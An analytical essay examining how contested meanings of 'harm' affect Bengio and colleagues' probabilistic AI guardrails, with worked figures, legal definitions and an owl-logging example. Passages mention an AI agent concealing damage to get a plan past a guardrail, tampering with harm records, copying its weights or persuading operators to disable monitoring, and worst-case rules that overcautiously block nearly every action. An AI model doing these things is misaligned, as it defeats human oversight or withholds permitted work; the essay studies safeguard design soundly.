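Predictor A behaves as Bengio expects. If it had put all its weight on the moralised reading, it would have returned 0.001 and the guardrail would have allowed the action. Predictor B also spreads its weight across readings, but it puts so little on the broadest one that the guardrail still allows the action. At this threshold, the broadest reading needs a weight of a little under 5 per cent to block the action. Averaging therefore allows a reading with moderate support to block an action, but readings with less support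 have little effect.

It is unclear whether predictor B has semantic coverage. If the designer intended the broadest reading, B assigns it a weight of 0.01, and the definition does not specify how small a weight must be to count as confident exclusion. Elsewhere in the paper, Bengio and colleagues count a predictor as confident if its probability is within ρ/2 of 0 or 1. By that standard, the answer depends on the chosen value of ρ, since B confidently excludes the reading if ρ is 0.1 but not if ρ is 0.01.

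The weights come from the prior, which favours short descriptions, and from how well each reading explains the training data. A reading gains weight if it accounts for when writers say "harm" and when they do not. Court judgments might favour the moralised reading, while in reports of drug trials, bad effects count as harms whether or not anyone is at fault. Adding a law library to the data could therefore move a predictor from A's weights towards B's without changing any fact about the official. Bengio and colleagues require that nobody select the data to bring about a particular effect, but someone who added the library with no such aim could still change the guardrail's decision.

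Changing the weights can have the same effect as changing the threshold. With a threshold of 0.01, the guardrail would block the action even if it used predictor B. Although Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the threshold is a normative choice, which society should make according to the kind of harm involved, nobody makes a comparable choice about the weights.

A working system would also have to estimate the average by sampling, which could miss readings with low weights. If each sample adopts one reading, chosen according to the weights, then 20 samples have about an 82 per cent chance of missing a reading with a weight of 0.01. If they miss it, predictor B would return roughly 0.007. However, the design allows the system to show the unobserved statements it considered along with its answer. If these included statements about what "harm" means, a person checking the answer could see which readings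 had produced it.

### Taking the worst plausible reading

The Bayesian Oracle paper by Bengio and colleagues raises a related concern about averaging. It describes a committee of wise people, exactly one of whom has the correct theory of the world, though nobody knows which. In a vote, the others may overrule the member who is right, but the committee cannot underestimate the danger if it acts on the highest estimate of harm from any member. Since some theories are more plausible than others, the paper develops two versions of this rule that take plausibility into account.

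One version (Proposition 3.3) multiplies each theory's posterior probability by the probability of harm under that theory, then uses the probability of harm from the theory with the largest product. If each reading of harm belongs to a separate theory, the products are 0.18, 0.006 and 0.0005 for predictor A, and 0.009, 0.006 and about 0.0007 for predictor B. The broadest reading has the largest product for both predictors, so the estimate is 0.90 and the guardrail blocks the action in both cases.

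The result for B holds by a narrow margin. If the weight of the broadest reading fell from 0.01 to 0.006, its product would be 0.0054. The rule would then pick the reading on which the official must be worse off on balance, and the estimate would drop from 0.90 to 0.02.

Bengio and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the true probability of harm is no higher than this rule's estimate. The proof assumes a list of theories that includes the true one, with a prior probability above zero, and that no two theories on the list assign the same probabilities to all observations. It also assumes that the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, an assumption Bengio and colleagues call unrealistic.

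The other version (Proposition 4.5) does not need independent observations or distinct theories. It ranks the theories by posterior probability and keeps each one whose probability is at least a fraction, f, of the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. The estimate is the highest probability of harm among the theories it keeps. The rule keeps the broadest reading for predictor A if f is 0.2 or less, and for predictor B if f is 0.01 or less. In either case, the estimate is 0.90 and the guardrail blocks the action.

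This version also guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true probability of harm never exceeds the estimate, provided f is smaller than δ times the prior probability of the true theory. If δ is 0.05, for 95 per cent confidence, and the true theory has a prior probability of 0.1, f must be below 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005. Nobody knows which theory is true, or what its prior probability is, so a careful designer would choose a very small f.

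The exploding-device experiment shows the drawback of a very small f. Each of the ten options has ten yes-or-no features, and one of 1,024 possible hidden patterns determines which features raise the reward. The agent first treats the patterns as equally likely, then learns from each reward. Bengio and colleagues ran 10,000 episodes with each guardrail.

When f was close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every option. Explosions were rare, but the agent earned little reward, even at thresholds that allowed more risk. When f was close to 1, the guardrail rarely rejected anything and explosions were frequent. The guardrail usually underestimated the danger of options that had an even chance of exploding. At middling values, it performed much like a guardrail that averaged over the theories, sometimes with more explosions and less reward, sometimes the reverse. The rule from Proposition 3.3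 was about as strict as a very small f, although the experiment did not meet its conditions. In this setting, the worst-case rules added safety mainly by preventing the agent from acting.

Bengio and colleagues list overcaution as the first open problem. They point out that some simple theories might fit even an arbitrarily large dataset and still count harmless actions as harmful. Disputes about the meaning of "harm" would make this worse. If any setback counts, hiring one applicant harms the others, and a vaccination campaign harms everyone who gets a sore arm. If failing to benefit someone counts, doing nothing is often harmful as well. A guardrail that blocked every action that is harmful under any seriously held reading could reject every option open to a hospital. In the experiment, an episode ended when the guardrail rejected all ten options, but a hospital would still have patients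 to treat.

Bengio and colleagues suggest that a mentor could demonstrate non-harmful behaviour for the agent to learn from. Such demonstrations might well teach the agent that hiring and vaccination are acceptable. They would teach it less about what harm is, because people often do things they think are harmful but justified. For example, a mentor who sent the bribery records might believe that doing so harmed the official and that the official deserved it.

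### Harm that is certain on one reading

*Safety from Honesty* uses the relative rule, which compares the log-odds of H if the system releases an answer with the log-odds if it abstains. Ambiguity affects this rule differently. Suppose a factory manager asks for a faster way to clean a chemical tank, and H is "a worker at the plant suffers harm this month". If harm includes bruises and lost bonuses, H is practically certain whatever the system does. If harm includes only serious injuries, H has a probability of 0.0001 when the system abstains and 0.01 when it recommends a method that leaves out a safety test.

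Let the broad reading have a weight of 0.3 and the narrow one a weight of 0.7. In another calculation with invented figures, the average probabilities are:

- If the system abstains: 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.0001 = 0.30007
- If it answers: 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.307

The log-odds of H rise by only about 0.03. On the narrow reading alone, they would rise by about 4.6, a hundredfold rise in the risk of serious injury. A designer who wanted to withhold any answer that at least doubled the odds of harm would set the limit, α, at about 0.69. With that limit, a system certain of the narrow reading would withhold the answer, but a system unsure between the two readings would release it, because the ambiguity hides the larger rise.

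Bengio and colleagues are right that a covered hazardous reading moves the rule towards withholding, but how far depends on the rival readings. If H were practically impossible on the other reading, whether or not the system answered, the combined rise would still be about 4.6, even with a weight of only 0.01 on the narrow reading. The relative rule therefore protects a minority reading much better than a fixed threshold on the average does, provided that no rival reading makes harm likely anyway. In the factory, the broad reading does make harm likely anyway, so including it makes the guardrail more permissive, even though it looks like the cautious choice because it counts more things as harm.

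A limit on the total rise over a whole deployment might catch the problem later. Suppose 100 such plants get the same answer, their accidents are independent, and H is harm to a worker at any of them. On the narrow reading, the probability of H is about 0.63, and the combined log-odds rise by about 1.9. That rise would exceed a low enough overall limit, but approving each answer separately does not ensure that the system stays within the limit. Bengio and colleagues say that, for each deployment, someone must either check or assume that it does.

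The relative rule also commits the designer to a view about the structure of harm. In the bribery case, let H be "the official suffers harm", and suppose the predictor assigns probability 1 to the claim that losing the job counts as harm. The probability of H is 0.90 if the agent sends the records and about 0.88 if it leaves the matter to the newspaper. Sending them raises the log-odds by only about 0.2, so a guardrail with a limit of 0.69 allows it. This matches the counterfactual comparative account, on which the agent does the official little or no harm. On a causal account, sending the records harms him even though the newspaper would have exposed him anyway. To apply the causal account, the designer would have to word H as "the agent's action harms the official", which is false if the agent does nothing.

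### Disputes that no data can settle

A Bayesian would normally reply that the starting weights matter less and less as evidence accumulates. This is true only if the rival theories predict different observations. For two theories, S and T, Bayes's rule gives

P(S | data) / P(T | data) = [P(S) / P(T)] × [P(data | S) / P(data | T)].

If both theories give the data the same probability, the likelihood ratio is 1, so the posterior odds between them equal the prior odds.

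Bengio and colleagues describe such a pair of theories in the Bayesian Oracle paper. On the actual-harm theory, H is true when harm has occurred, and on the recorded-harm theory, H is true when some mechanism has recorded harm. As long as the mechanism works properly, the two theories predict the same data, so their probabilities keep their prior ratio. If the mechanism fails, the evidence favours the wrong theory, because the system observes only what the mechanism recorded. Bengio and colleagues conclude that we should not expect the actual-harm theory to end up more probable. They add that a worst-case rule with a small enough f would probably keep both theories under consideration until the mechanism first failed. If the actual-harm theory counted tampering with the records as harmful, an AI system could then try to avoid tampering with them.

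Readings of "harm" can form the same kind of pair. Two theories might agree about everything anyone will ever observe, including who will say that the official was harmed, and differ only over whether H is true of a man who loses a post he was selling. If the theories start with weights of 0.3 and 0.5, their weights will stay in the ratio 3 to 5 however much the predictor reads. The pair also violates the condition in Proposition 3.3 that all theories must be distinct, so the proof that the true theory eventually prevails does not apply.

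*Safety from Honesty* gives a less troubling example of theories that data cannot distinguish. In one causal model, an object's mass in kilograms determines its mass in pounds, and in another the pounds determine the kilograms. Nobody needs to know which model is right, because no decision depends on it. The two readings of "harm", however, lead to different decisions about the records.

Data can still show a lot about how people use the word "harm". If writers never described deserved losses as harm, that would be strong evidence that they do not use the word for every setback. Semantic anchoring should also rule out eccentric readings, such as one on which nothing that happens on a Tuesday is harmful, because they take longer to state and fit badly with what people write. But "worse off on balance" and "wrongful setback" are both common meanings of the word, and each fits a large part of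 the data.

Suppose the predictor learns that 60 per cent of writers count deserved losses as harm and 40 per cent do not, and can infer which group a writer belongs to from their other work. It can then explain every sentence about harm in its data. More data might make the 60 per cent figure more precise, but it would not show whether the official is harmed. The predictor could return 0.6, but that would describe how people use the word, while a question in factual syntax is meant to be about whether the official is harmed.

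When the evidence cannot rule out any more readings of "harm", the choice between those that remain depends on the prior. Bengio and colleagues call their prior neutral because it takes no account of what happens when people use the predictions. A preference for short descriptions is sensible when choosing between theories of planetary motion, since simple theories have often predicted well, but it is hard to see why a short definition of harm should be more likely to be correct than a long one. Which definition is shorter also depends on the available vocabulary. For example, "wrongful setback" is short if the language already has a word for "wrongful".

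Their main safety theorem does not remove this problem, because it uses the ideal Bayesian posterior to measure danger. A predictor counts as dangerous if the guarded system would raise the log-odds of H too far, as calculated from that posterior. If the posterior gives the broadest reading a weight of 0.01, a predictor that reproduces the posterior exactly is accurate by definition, and the theorem provides no independent standard for faulting the predictor. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not settle whether the posterior identifies the relevant hazards.

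### The reply on contested claims

Bengio and colleagues note that non-cognitivism is controversial, and they do not want their design to depend on accepting or rejecting it. Recording "torture is wrong" only as something that agent A said keeps the data neutral on whether non-cognitivism is true.

Under Requirement 4.6, the Explainer must consider whether an asserted claim is true, which also makes it hard for the predictor to stay neutral. The record of what agent A said leads to a variable for "torture is wrong", and like every variable named by a statement, it must be either true or false in each possible world. A non-cognitivist would object that this assumes moral claims are true or false, which the design was supposed to leave open.

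A predictor could avoid the dispute by denying that agent A asserted a claim about the world. Bengio and colleagues treat "Red is the best color" this way, so it needs no truth variable. But someone has to decide which sentences get this treatment. For "torture is wrong", that means choosing between the non-cognitivists, who would group it with the sentence about red, and their opponents, who would group it with claims that can be true or false, such as "the Earth is flat". Recording who said what postpones this decision until the predictor has to explain why they said it.

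Alternatively, the variable could be a tool for calculation. A demographer can use "the average family" to predict demand for housing without believing that any family has 1.7 children. Similarly, "torture is wrong" might help to predict votes and protests whether or not it states a fact. Philosophers of any view could accept this. But the variable's probability would not be an estimate of whether anything is true, so designers whose guardrail relied on that probability would need a different argument for trusting it.

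The problem is less severe for "harm" than for "wrong", because many statements about harm, such as the one about nerve gas in a station, are true on every serious reading. Bengio and colleagues claim accuracy only for determinate statements, which include these. The limit matters in disputed cases, where hedging was supposed to make the guardrail cautious.

A predictor can be right or wrong about the posterior even when the meaning of harm is disputed. "The posterior probability that the official is harmed is below 0.2" is a mathematical claim about the prior and the data, and it is true or false even if "the official is harmed" is neither. The right answer would be 0.187 for a system with predictor A's weights and 0.016 for one with predictor B's. Each system would have calculated correctly from its own prior and data, but that gives no reason to prefer one figure to the other as an estimate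 of harm.

### Doubt about meaning and disagreement about values

The definition of semantic coverage refers to "the intended reading", which suits cases where somebody had a definite meaning in mind. Suppose an engineer tells a warehouse robot to avoid harm and means bodily injury, but the predictor assigns some probability to her also meaning damage to goods. The question has a correct answer, which she could give in a sentence. Until she does, it makes sense to give weight to everything she might have meant, and an unnecessary refusal may cause only a short delay.

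People can't resolve a disagreement about values by explaining what they meant. Suppose a hospital's AI agent proposes a post-mortem on a man with no living relatives, whose religion forbade cutting the bodies of the dead. Members of his religion believe that the post-mortem would harm him. Others believe that nothing can be bad for him any more. Both groups take "harm him" to mean "be bad for him", and they agree about what the pathologist will do.

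If the predictor gives the religious view a weight of 2 per cent, a guardrail with a fixed threshold of 5 per cent lets the post-mortem go ahead. It would also allow an operation with a 2 per cent risk of a serious accident. But a surgeon who performs 1,000 such operations can expect about 20 accidents, whereas 1,000 post-mortems on members of this religion harm either all of the dead or none of them. If the hospital also capped the probability of ever causing harm at 5 per cent, the cap would rule out a third operation, because the cumulative risk over three operations is about 5.9 per cent. It would never stop the post-mortems, because the probability that at least one causes harm stays at 2 per cent however many are performed, so the same small group's view would be overridden every time.

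The relative rule would give the opposite result. If the probability of harm without the post-mortem is 0.0001, an increase to about 0.02 raises the log-odds by about 5.3, which exceeds the limit of 0.69, so the guardrail refuses. But it would also refuse if the religious view had a weight of only 0.0002, since that would triple the probability of harm and raise the log-odds by about 1.1. With this limit, the guardrail would block an otherwise harmless action if almost any fringe view counted it as harmful.

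In the Bayesian Oracle paper, one member of the committee is right, and averaging and the worst-case rule are both ways of coping with not knowing which one. A dispute about values may also have a correct view, as Putnam thought, but the data may never identify it. If no view is correct, the weights work more like votes than estimates of who is right, and groups that have written more get extra votes. People might still accept a weighted average as a compromise, or they might think that a minority should have a veto over what happens to its own members' bodies. For example, the hospital could let patients refuse a post-mortem in advance, so that nobody would have to estimate the probability that the religion is right.

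## Replacing "harm" with descriptive or attributed predicates

If a patient has signed a form refusing a post-mortem, the hospital's AI agent only has to check for the form and doesn't need the probability that a post-mortem would harm him. A guardrail's designer can likewise replace a question about harm with an easier one. A descriptive question is about an event, such as whether the pathologist will open the body. An attributed question is about what somebody would say, such as whether most members of the patient's religion would call the outcome harmful. The designer can also keep the word "harm" but stipulate a definition, as lawmakers often do. All of these make the predictor's task more factual, but the value judgment still has to be made elsewhere.

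### Counting deaths and damage

Two American states have written descriptive events into their laws on the most advanced AI models. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires large developers to publish how they assess and manage "catastrophic risk". The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an online archive of AI laws, defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to either of two results. One is the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people, and the other is more than $1 billion in damage to property or loss of it. The losses must come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of these things:

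- It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It acts without meaningful human oversight, and its conduct is a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

New York has adopted the same definition. An amendment to the state's RAISE Act replaced an earlier term with "catastrophic risk", according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, adds that a fall in equity value does not count as lost property.

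These laws impose duties on companies and do not specify what a guardrail should block, but a designer could borrow their thresholds. The predictor would then estimate the probability that more than 50 people die or suffer serious injury in one incident. Death certificates and hospital records would settle most cases. Such a predicate is close to neutral in content, because people with opposite views of what makes a life go well would get the same count.

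The value judgment lies in the choice of thresholds. A serious injury counts as much as a death under these thresholds. Ten incidents that kill 40 people each do not qualify, although they kill 400 in total. Because the other threshold is in dollars, destroying one expensive business district may qualify when ruining many more poor farmers does not. Legislators also changed the casualty threshold as they negotiated. A California Assembly committee's analysis of what appears to be an earlier draft of SB 53 gives a threshold of more than 100 people, while a later Assembly analysis gives more than 50.

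SB 53 still uses some evaluative words, and it does not define "serious", "material" or "meaningful". A predictor can put a risk at one in 10,000, but someone still has to decide whether that is material. The meaning of "murder" depends on criminal law, which distinguishes it from justified killing. A lawyer can apply the rules on self-defence while thinking them too generous, but the legislature's moral judgments still affect which deaths count. The definition also excludes risks from lawful activity of the federal government, however many people might die.

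Most of what people call harm falls below these thresholds. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) points out that SB 53 concentrates on catastrophe rather than on bias, misinformation or privacy. The official's dismissal in the bribery case would not count. Suppose a model miscalculates drug doses for a chain of hospitals while doctors supervise it, and 200 patients die. Even this is not a catastrophic risk under either law, because the model has not helped with a weapon, committed an unsupervised crime or escaped anyone's control. That may be reasonable in a law about extreme dangers, but a guardrail that used the full definition would not cover these deaths.

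### Sample events for Scientist AI

Bengio and colleagues' sample events for H mix descriptive and evaluative words. In one, the system has meaningfully reduced human oversight, for example by copying its weights, setting up lasting communication channels outside the audited infrastructure, or persuading operators to disable monitoring. An auditor could detect the first two from server logs. Persuasion is harder to classify, because an operator might disable a monitor after the system correctly reports that the monitor is faulty.

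A designer could avoid the word "meaningfully" by asking whether a shutdown command will take more than 60 seconds to work. Engineers can test that, but the question doesn't cover cases where the system talks the operator out of giving the command.

The event about concentrated resources covers economic, computational and political resources. Unlike money and computing power, political influence has no unit, so anyone who measures it has to decide, for example, how many newspapers count as much as a seat in parliament.

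For the mental-health chatbot, replacing "severe mental-health harm" with "admission to a psychiatric hospital" would make the event much easier to check. But it would miss a user who cuts off all her friends and never sees a doctor, and it would count one who was admitted after the chatbot rightly persuaded her to seek treatment. Both versions cover only "initially healthy" users, so they exclude people who were already ill and may be the most vulnerable.

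The safety argument in *Safety from Honesty* gives designers another reason to prefer large events, because it covers harms that a predictor could cause only through many coordinated errors or very large ones. For example, Bengio and colleagues imagine 100 safety-critical turns of conversation with each of 100 chatbot users. If 1 per cent of predictors make any given error in the dangerous direction, and the errors are independent, the fraction that make all 10,000 errors is 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They stress that the figures are only illustrative and that their theorem does not assume independence.

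By contrast, the official could lose his job over a single wrong estimate. The same calculation with one error gives 1 per cent, which offers little reassurance. A designer who wants the theorem to apply therefore has a technical reason to choose harms that build up over many decisions, whether or not those harms matter most.

### Asking what a group would say

An attributed predicate for the bribery case might be "Most of a panel of nine local residents, after reading an account of the case, would say that sending the records harmed the official." People can agree on whether this is true even if they disagree about ethics. Classifying an outcome then means forecasting what a panel would say, and a designer could check such forecasts by convening real panels for a sample of cases.

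Bengio and colleagues want the guardrail to ask about harm itself, because a query about communication acts "would only tell us what a human would say". That is a fair objection to treating the panel's vote as the truth about the official. But it does not show that the predictor would be imitating the panel, because how nine people would vote is a factual question whose answer the predictor can estimate, just as it estimates what the regulator will do.

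But someone has to choose who is on the panel, and the official's family, the businesses that paid him and the taxpayers he cheated would probably vote differently. Asking only the person affected fits the view that a person's own evaluation determines what harms them, and the official would almost certainly say yes. This method doesn't work for the dead, newborn babies or animals, because they can't be asked.

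The panel's verdict also depends on what its members know. Some residents might change their votes if they learned that a newspaper would have exposed the official anyway. A panel of 18th-century doctors would have seen no harm in bleeding a feverish patient. Giving the panel all the relevant facts would correct such errors, but someone must choose which facts are relevant. An account of every consequence of an action would be too long for anyone to read, so the forecast would be about a panel that no designer could convene.

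If the panel knows only what the public knows, an AI agent could get a plan past the guardrail by concealing the damage, since people do not object to what they never find out. The question would therefore have to specify that the panel learns what the agent hid.

The voting rule can matter more than either of these choices. Suppose the official has lost his job and 40 per cent of residents would call this harm. If nine residents chosen at random vote without conferring, the probability that at least one says yes is 0.99. The probability that a majority says yes is 0.27, and that all nine do is 0.0003. The predictor knows the same things about the residents in each case. Requiring only one yes gives minorities something like a veto, while requiring all nine would let through almost anything that people disagree about.

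### The same choices in trained refusals

Chatbots trained to refuse harmful requests already depend on judgments of this kind. At Anthropic, paid workers first judged which of two answers was more harmful, and later a language model did so by applying written principles. Training on these choices shaped what the chatbot would refuse.

Anthropic did not choose the group of workers to represent anyone in particular. The workers saw a conversation but not what happened to the user afterwards. Training then served as a voting rule by combining their choices into a single score. A user who gets a refusal cannot tell how much of it was due to the choice of workers, their instructions or the way training combined their answers.

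An attributed predicate states these choices in a sentence, which makes them easier to test. Anthropic could not isolate the effect of rewording its instructions to workers, but a designer with a good predictor could keep the panel the same, ask the question in both wordings and compare the probabilities. To change the panel, the designer would edit the question instead of collecting new labels and retraining a chatbot.

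Training on ratings rewards a chatbot for giving answers that raters like, whereas a predictor of votes is rewarded only for forecasting them correctly. But neither method can identify harm where the people chosen to judge it see none. If a panel sees no harm in wife-beating, an accurate predictor will forecast that vote, and a safeguard that relies on the forecast won't block the beating.

### An owl under changing definitions

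American wildlife law has relied on stipulated definitions, since animals cannot sit on panels. The Endangered Species Act of 1973 forbids people to "take" an endangered animal, and defines "take" as harass, harm, pursue, hunt, shoot, wound, kill, trap, capture or collect. The Act does not define "harm", so the agencies that enforce it wrote their own definitions. The agencies have now withdrawn these definitions, and *Rescinding the Definition of "Harm" Under the Endangered Species Act* (Federal Register, 2026) explains the history.

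In 1975, the Fish and Wildlife Service defined harm as an act or omission that actually injures or kills wildlife. The definition included acts that annoy animals enough to significantly disrupt their breeding, feeding or sheltering, and damage to the environment that has such effects. The agency narrowed the definition in 1981, because it could be read as forbidding habitat changes that injured no animal, to "an act which actually kills or injures wildlife". It still covered significant habitat damage that killed or injured animals by impairing essential behaviour such as feeding.

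The Supreme Court upheld the 1981 definition in *Babbitt v. Sweet Home* (1995). At the time, courts deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law, even if it was not the best one. Justice Antonin Scalia, joined by two other justices, argued in dissent that "harm" should take its meaning from the verbs around it, which describe acts aimed at particular animals. In 2024, the Court ended this deference to agencies and told judges to look for a law's single best meaning.

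In April 2025, the Fish and Wildlife Service and the National Marine Fisheries Service proposed to rescind their definitions of harm. After receiving about 358,000 public comments, they published a final rule on 14 July 2026 that removed the definitions without replacing them. They had concluded that Scalia's reading was the best. The rule took effect on 14 September. On the same day, according to Mondaq's *Rescission Of The "Harm" Rule*, the Fish and Wildlife Service issued a memo under which a take must be an act intentionally directed at a particular living animal, with no intervening cause.

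To see what these changes do to a probability, imagine a company that wants to log a forest where a pair of northern spotted owls live. Ecologists agree on the following forecast, whose figures are invented:

- **0.02:** A falling tree kills or injures an owl.
- **0.60:** No tree hits an owl, but at least one starves after losing its hunting ground.
- **0.30:** The owls' feeding is badly disrupted, but none of them dies or suffers an injury.
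- **0.08:** The owls carry on much as before.

| Meaning of "harm" | Outcomes that count | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 definition, read broadly | Death, injury or badly disrupted feeding | 0.92 |
| 1981 definition | Death or injury | 0.62 |
| 2026 memo's reading | None, because the loggers are not aiming at the owls | 0 |

A guardrail with a threshold of 0.05 would block the logging under either old definition and allow it under the memo, though the facts about owls and forests are the same in every row. The gap can be even wider for forest where no owl currently lives. Chaney's *Tweak to Endangered Species Act could allow widespread development* quotes the government's position that changing unoccupied habitat is never a take, "however certain its eventual effect on the species".

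The intention requirement also affects deaths unrelated to habitat. Grist's *Trump is gutting the Endangered Species Act* describes North Atlantic right whales, which die mainly from ship strikes and entanglement in fishing gear. About 380 are left, and 43 have died since 2017. Delcianna Winders, who directs an animal-law institute at Vermont Law and Graduate School, points out that nobody sets out to hit a whale, and expects the government to use the new reading against speed limits for ships. It is unclear how far the reading goes. The Federal Register notice treats the accidental catch of an endangered fish as a take that needs a permit, which is hard to reconcile with requiring intention.

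Under the 1981 definition, an ecologist could arrive at 0.62 without deciding whether starvation is bad for an owl, although "significant" and "essential" would still require some judgment. Choosing the definition involves a larger value judgment. The agencies present their choice as a reading of the law and say that other parts of the Act still protect habitat, such as by restricting federal projects. But Interior Secretary Doug Burgum also complained that the old approach drove up costs and turned routine activity into a "regulatory trap", as quoted in KMUW's *Conservationists sound the alarm on Trump's Endangered Species Act changes* (2026).

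The groups challenging the rule argue in the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Seeks to Protect America's Wildlife From Trump Administration* (2026) that it contradicts scientific understanding of how much animals depend on habitat. Science can establish that owls starve when they lose their forest, but not whether a landowner should be held responsible. Much of the dispute is about how to divide the burden of conservation between landowners and the government.

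The argument over what "harm" means continued after the definition was rescinded, because the word is still in the Act. KMUW reported in late October 2026 that 21 states, several tribes and conservation groups were suing. A predictor asked about "harm" under the Act would need to be told which definition to use, since an official who wrote in 2010 that logging had harmed owls could have been right under the rules of the time but wrong under the memo's.

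### Sixty-six kinds of harm

A designer who finds one definition too narrow could use a long list of specific harms. *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (Khan and Prithula, 2026) sorts more than 66 types of harm into 11 categories. The types include bodily injury, job loss, damaged ecosystems and water supply failures. A predictor could give a separate probability for each type, which would be far more informative than a single probability of "harm".

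The list is still evaluative. Khan and Prithula define harm as "any adverse effect or damage", and deciding whether an effect is adverse takes the same kind of value judgment as deciding whether it is harmful. They acknowledge that every harm taxonomy contains value judgments about what counts as harm and whose harm matters. For example, theirs includes the dead among possible victims, at least through damage to their identity, reputation or digital legacy. Anyone who thinks nothing can be bad for a dead person would reject that entry.

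To show that their choices are not arbitrary, Khan and Prithula rated how directly each of 11 ethical theories condemns each category of harm. The published averages fit a scale from 0 (neutral) to 3 (direct condemnation). Physical or medical harm averages 2.91, and digital and technological harm has the lowest average, 1.64. They report statistically significant consensus on all 11 categories, strong on nine and moderate on two.

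The significance tests add little. They appear to test whether each average is above 0, but Khan and Prithula never rate a theory as neutral, so every score is at least 1 and no category could have failed. They also chose the theories and assigned the ratings themselves. The exercise usefully suggests that people with different moral outlooks could accept the broad categories, but they might still disagree about which cases belong in them.

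A guardrail that uses the list still needs a rule for weighing the outcomes on it. In the bribery case, sending the records leads to job loss and lost social standing, while withholding them damages the justice system, and all three outcomes are on the list.

Merging or splitting entries in the list can also change what the guardrail allows, even if nobody changes their mind about how bad anything is. The list has separate entries for losses of medical, social and financial privacy but a single entry for bodily harm and injury. Suppose an action has a 4 per cent chance of causing each kind of privacy loss and never causes more than one. It would pass a 5 per cent threshold for every entry, despite a 12 per cent chance of some loss of privacy. An action with a 6 per cent chance of causing a bruise would fail.

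### Is a visible choice enough?

Defenders of explicit predicates can accept that every one of them contains a value judgment, as long as people can see the judgment and argue with it. A critic who thinks "more than 50 people" is too high a threshold can propose ten, and the predictor can show what difference that would make. On this view, a predictor can answer a value-laden question if someone else has chosen the values openly and can be made to defend them. Alexandrova's procedural objectivity is similar, but it also requires that the people affected have a fair chance to challenge the choice.

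The history of the Endangered Species Act partly supports this. Because the agencies had put their definition in writing, opponents could challenge it in the Supreme Court, and the public could later comment on the proposal to remove it. Nobody can do that with a judgment hidden in a chatbot's weights. But making a choice visible doesn't necessarily give the public much say in it. The agencies allowed 30 days for comments, turned down requests for more time and held no public hearings.

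SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review some of the law's definitions every year, including "frontier model". The review does not cover "catastrophic risk", the definition that contains the most important value judgments, though the legislature can still amend it.

Making the designer's choice visible lets people separate disputes about the predictor's forecast from disputes about the designer's values, which they can't do when given only a probability of "harm." It doesn't settle whether the designer had any right to choose for everyone else, which depends on how the choice was made.

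### Harms that nobody listed

A more practical objection is that explicit lists fail in unforeseen cases, which are the ones people wanted a general word for. People can see that a guardrail should block nerve gas without the concept of harm, but the word is useful when an AI system does something new and they recognise that it is bad for someone before they have a name for it.

Suppose an agent raising money for a charity discovers that lonely people give more after quarrelling with their families, and starts provoking quarrels. No one dies and no property is damaged, so a guardrail based on the thresholds in SB 53 would not stop it. One based on Khan and Prithula's list would, because the list includes the loss of family bonds. A list can be extended to cover any harm that a critic describes, but a capable agent searching for ways around the guardrail may first find a harm that neither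 the list's critics nor its defenders have thought of.

General words can cover unforeseen cases, but they also give power to whoever interprets them, which in a guardrail is the predictor. Most of the verbs in the Endangered Species Act name familiar things that people do to animals. "Harm" is broader, which allowed the Fish and Wildlife Service to apply it to the destruction of habitat. Supporters thought the word was meant for such cases, while opponents thought the agency was giving itself control over private land.

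A panel of residents can object to something that no designer imagined, so attributed predicates handle unforeseen cases better than lists do. The panel can do this because the question it is asked still uses the general word "harm". The residents have to decide what the word means, and the predictor has to anticipate how they will apply it to a new case.

A designer could also combine a list with a general question. The guardrail would block an action automatically if a listed event was too likely. If no listed event was likely but the predictor gave a high probability of "harm" in the ordinary sense, the guardrail would hold the action for a person to review. It would catch the fundraising agent if the predictor counted the quarrels as harm, and it might hold the bribery records too. The reviewer could then query the predictor about what would happen to the official and judge whether that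 is a reason to withhold the records from the regulator. This works only if the general question returns a high probability of harm, which may never happen if the predictor gives little weight to the relevant reading of "harm".
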